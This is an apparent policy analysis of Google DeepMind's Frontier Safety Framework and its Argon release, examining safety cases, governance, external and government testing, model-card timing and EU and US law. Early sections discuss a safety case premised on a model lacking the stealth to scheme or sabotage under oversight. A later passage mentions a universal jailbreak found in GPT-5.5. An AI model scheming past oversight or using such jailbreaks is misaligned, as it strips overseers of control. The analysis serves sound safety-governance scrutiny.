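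In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers praised Google for publishing the safety case and for being unusually open about what could defeat it. But they could not tell whether Google had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research. They also could not tell whether it covered the model alone or one with tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

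The reviewers' most serious objection was to the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google had inferred from this premise that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting the premise and offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code it had installed sent over four million orders into the market in 45 minutes.

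Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was below $1 billion, the reviewers' own financial measure of severe harm. Google could also reply that both were accidents, which staff could start to repair as soon as they noticed them, while a saboteur would have to avoid suspicion for longer. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one change, approved in the normal way by people who meant well, can do enormous damage, so a model with access to the right system might need to make only one.

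The reviewers also recommended that a safety case state what evidence would invalidate it. This matters here because the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are deliberately building some of them. Understanding its own situation, for example, makes an assistant more useful. Argon already has too many of these abilities for Google to reuse the argument.

### How the steps apply to Argon

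Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the biological and cyber CCLs. Version 3.1 requires a safety case for a model that "has reached" a CCL but does not mention models that may have reached one. Google prepared a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which was in the same position, so doing less for Argon would be hard to justify.

Google could still argue that Argon lacked dangerous capabilities in chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it had placed the model below even the lower thresholds in those areas. It needed an argument about safeguards for biology and cyberattacks. In its Argon report, Google DeepMind assesses the safeguards' coverage, then their robustness, and then draws a conclusion. A safeguard case would follow the same order, although no heading in that part of the report uses the term "safeguard case".

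The two stages of Argon's release needed different arguments about cyber risk. Vetted defenders had a version without cyber guardrails, so the argument for giving them access had to depend on who they were, how few they were and how well they controlled access. The argument for public release had to depend on filters, monitoring and bans. Evidence for one stage is little help in assessing the other. For instance, a jailbreak test is irrelevant to a user for whom Google has already lifted the refusals.

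Google had much more warning in cybersecurity than in biology. Its models had been above the cyber alert threshold since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave it well over a year to carry out a response plan. Gemini 3 Pro came less than a year before Argon and was below the CBRN alert threshold. If no model in between reached that threshold, Argon used up the whole safety buffer at once. Google should explain whether any of those models reached it.

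### When a rival's model counts in Google's favour

Google can judge a release less risky if a rival's public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, because "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It lists this consideration for misuse, but not for AI research or misalignment. The omission is sensible, since a competitor's misaligned model does not make Google's own safer.

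The total risk can grow even if the reasoning is correct for every release. Suppose two firms take turns releasing models, and each will accept up to $25 million of added harm per release. Attackers always use whichever model helps them most. Each new model is slightly better protected than the rival's last one but also more capable, and on balance it adds $20 million of expected harm a year.

| Release (all figures invented) | Added harm the firm counts | Total expected harm a year |
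|---|---|---|
| Firm A, first model | $20 million | $20 million |
| Firm B, first model | $20 million | $40 million |
| Firm A, second model | $20 million | $60 million |
| Firm B, second model | $20 million | $80 million |
| Firm A, third model | $20 million | $100 million |
| Firm B, third model | $20 million | $120 million |

Neither firm ever exceeds its limit, but the total ends up almost five times as high as the limit.

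The same figures support Google's side of the argument. If Firm A alone withdrew all its models at the end, attackers would use Firm B's, and the harm would stay at $120 million. If Firm B alone withdrew, the harm would fall only to $100 million. The harm would fall to zero only if both firms withdrew. A firm that withdrew alone would deprive its honest customers of a useful product and prevent little or no harm. It could also increase the harm if attackers switched from its model to one with weaker safeguards.

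Google is right that withholding one model may achieve very little, but a rule that every firm can follow in this way does not limit the total risk. The clause is also loose about which rivals count. One passage compares Google's model with rivals that are "similarly capable", while another gives the example of a rival at the same threshold with less effective safeguards. Because there is only one cyber CCL, a rival's model could have barely reached it while Google's is far beyond it, and both would count as being at the same threshold.

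OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework attached conditions to a similar clause. Before relaxing its requirements because of a rival, OpenAI had to publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google could adopt the same conditions and publish the total added risk alongside the marginal risk. Its assessors already have to consider the total, because its CCLs measure uplift against a world without generative AI.

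### Who inside Google can stop a release?

Google says only that "the appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable. In version 3.1's single short paragraph on governance, Google describes its structure as well established and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with a way to escalate problems. It names no specific bodies there, although in version 2.0 it gave examples of those that would approve a response plan, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

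The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, points out that the framework does not specify who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. These details matter most when a release is controversial. If a safety team thinks a jailbreak is serious and a product team has a launch date, the outcome may depend on whether the safety team can stop the launch or only advise against it.

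OpenAI's 2025 framework was more specific. An internal advisory group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided whether to accept them, and a board committee oversaw the process. Outsiders can therefore see whom to hold responsible, although a good decision isn't guaranteed because leaders can overrule their advisers.

Google may have stronger controls than it describes, since a company of its size has many layers of legal and compliance review. Publishing an organisation chart would not by itself make a model safer, but outsiders cannot give Google credit for controls they cannot see. Google also reviews its adherence to the framework at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" examine the result. It has not promised to publish that review, though doing so would be one of the easiest ways to show that the process works.

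### What outside testers can and cannot check

Google chooses its outside testers for their expertise. It used their findings when deciding whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached a CCL, but did not name the testers. A comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter suggested that publicly named testers could confirm at release that Google had described their findings fairly, even if their full reports took longer. Some testers, particularly those who work on weapons, may want to stay anonymous, but Google could still describe the conditions they worked under.

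Timing also limits outside tests. Outsiders tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and such a gap can matter more for safeguards than for abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AISI took six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix, but the public had no confirmation from AISI. Because safeguards can change in a day, the people who break them should also test the final version.

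In December 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its partnership with AISI from testing to joint research, which includes sharing its models, data and ideas (Google DeepMind, 2025). AISI will probably understand Gemini better as a result, but it will also depend on Google for access it would not want to lose, which could make it less detached. That dependence is less of a problem for a government body than for a company that Google pays, but it is a good reason for AISI to publish its own results, as it did for OpenAI's models in December 2026.

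Google promises outside involvement only where it finds this necessary or appropriate. Anthropic has gone further by saying that it will seek outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions, and METR has already reviewed some of its reports. Google published its scheming safety case, which allowed others to criticize it in detail, but a review before release could have influenced the decision to release the model.

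### Government review before release

The US government now tests some of Google's models before their public release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026) reports that CAISI had carried out more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

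Officials may test models with some safeguards reduced or removed. This is the right way to find out what a model can do. Government experts may also know about threats that Google's staff do not. But to find out whether the safeguards work, officials would have to attack the version that the public will use.

The agreements are voluntary, as Tom's Hardware noted. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework with government access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis called the result a licensing system in practice. Google took part in the voluntary process for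 Argon, but Anthropic's forced withdrawal had given it a strong reason not to refuse.

This gives the government more power over a release than any other outsider has, with very little public explanation. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed report on a model's weaknesses would help attackers. But if officials don't publish even their criteria, the public can't tell whether they approved a model because it was safe or delayed one for political reasons.

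Google's own promise to inform governments covers fewer cases. Google aims to share information when a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The promise does not apply if Google believes its safeguards have dealt with the danger, as it presumably did before releasing Argon. Governments would learn most from being informed in these cases, because they could check whether Google was right about its safeguards.

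### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Two weeks later, Google still had not published one. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits, including the Seoul commitments on disclosing its models' abilities, limits and risks. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming".

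Google published a six-page card later in April. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, called its safety information "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would follow once the final version was fully available. In its documentation for the preview version, Google described this as its normal policy and said it publishes one technical report for each family of models.

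The policy was consistent, but it set the wrong deadline. People could misuse the model as soon as they had access to it, whether or not Google called it a preview. Google should have published the model card when it released the model, even if a longer report came later.

On 28 April, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card but did not name them. The campaign group PauseAI, which organised an open letter about the matter, accused Google of violating the spirit of one Seoul commitment by publishing late, and of explicitly violating another by not saying whether governments had taken part in the tests. Google later said it had given AISI the model only after the public release.

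The first charge is weaker, as PauseAI's own wording shows, because the Seoul text set no deadline for each model's report. The second is harder to answer because Google had promised to explain how outsiders such as governments took part, if they did, and reporters had asked it directly. AISI also got access too late for its findings to have influenced the release.

Google's reporting has improved since July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the detail in Google's biological and chemical reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate. It rated the detail in Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus as high, and found no such reporting from DeepSeek on R1.

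Google published its safety results for Gemini 3 Pro when it released the model in November 2025. A separate report gave a verdict for each danger and described the threat models, the main tests and the outside findings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards. The Argon report is longer still, at more than 90 pages, and covers safeguards and trusted access as well as abilities. Length does not prove quality, but readers can now see how Google reached many of its conclusions, which they could not do from the six pages it published in April 2025.

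Restricted releases still get less attention. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates Argon's card 13 October, the day of the wider release and almost two weeks after the first defenders received the model. When the newest entry in the index was dated 5 November, the index had no card for Gemini 4 Carbon, which vetted defenders already had. Google may reasonably want to finish adjusting the guardrails before describing them. A short card for vetted users would be enough in the meantime, because the main facts about a model's abilities do not depend on its public guardrails.

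### What the law now requires

Laws now determine some of what Google reports. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The code, which Google signed in 2025, covers the same four kinds of severe risk as Google's framework: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of frontier models.

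| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **Main documents** | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office | A public framework, and a public summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | A public safety framework |
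| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

The EU's rules are the most demanding. Under the code, Google normally has to give the AI Office its report by the time it puts a model on the market, and must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also has to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or Google has looked for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The AI Office therefore gets much of the information about remaining risk that the public lacks. Google has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to reduce the risk.

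SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Google must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also describe how much outside evaluators took part in its assessments, which was one of the points in dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and it requires Google to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

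However, a law that holds a company to its own framework also gives it a reason to word that framework vaguely. Google would find it much harder to break a promise that the "appropriate governance function" will approve every release than a promise that its safety council will. The laws would be stronger if they required developers to state who decides whether to release a model and how much risk that person or body may accept.

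Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so a European fine of 3% would be around $12 billion. An American fine of $1 million would equal about 80 seconds of that revenue. The European fine is large enough to affect when Google releases a model, while the American fines matter mainly for the bad publicity they would bring.

None of the three laws requires Google to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but it would normally do so after people had started using it. Unless the US government intervenes, as it did with Anthropic, someone at Google makes the final decision on whether to release a Gemini model.
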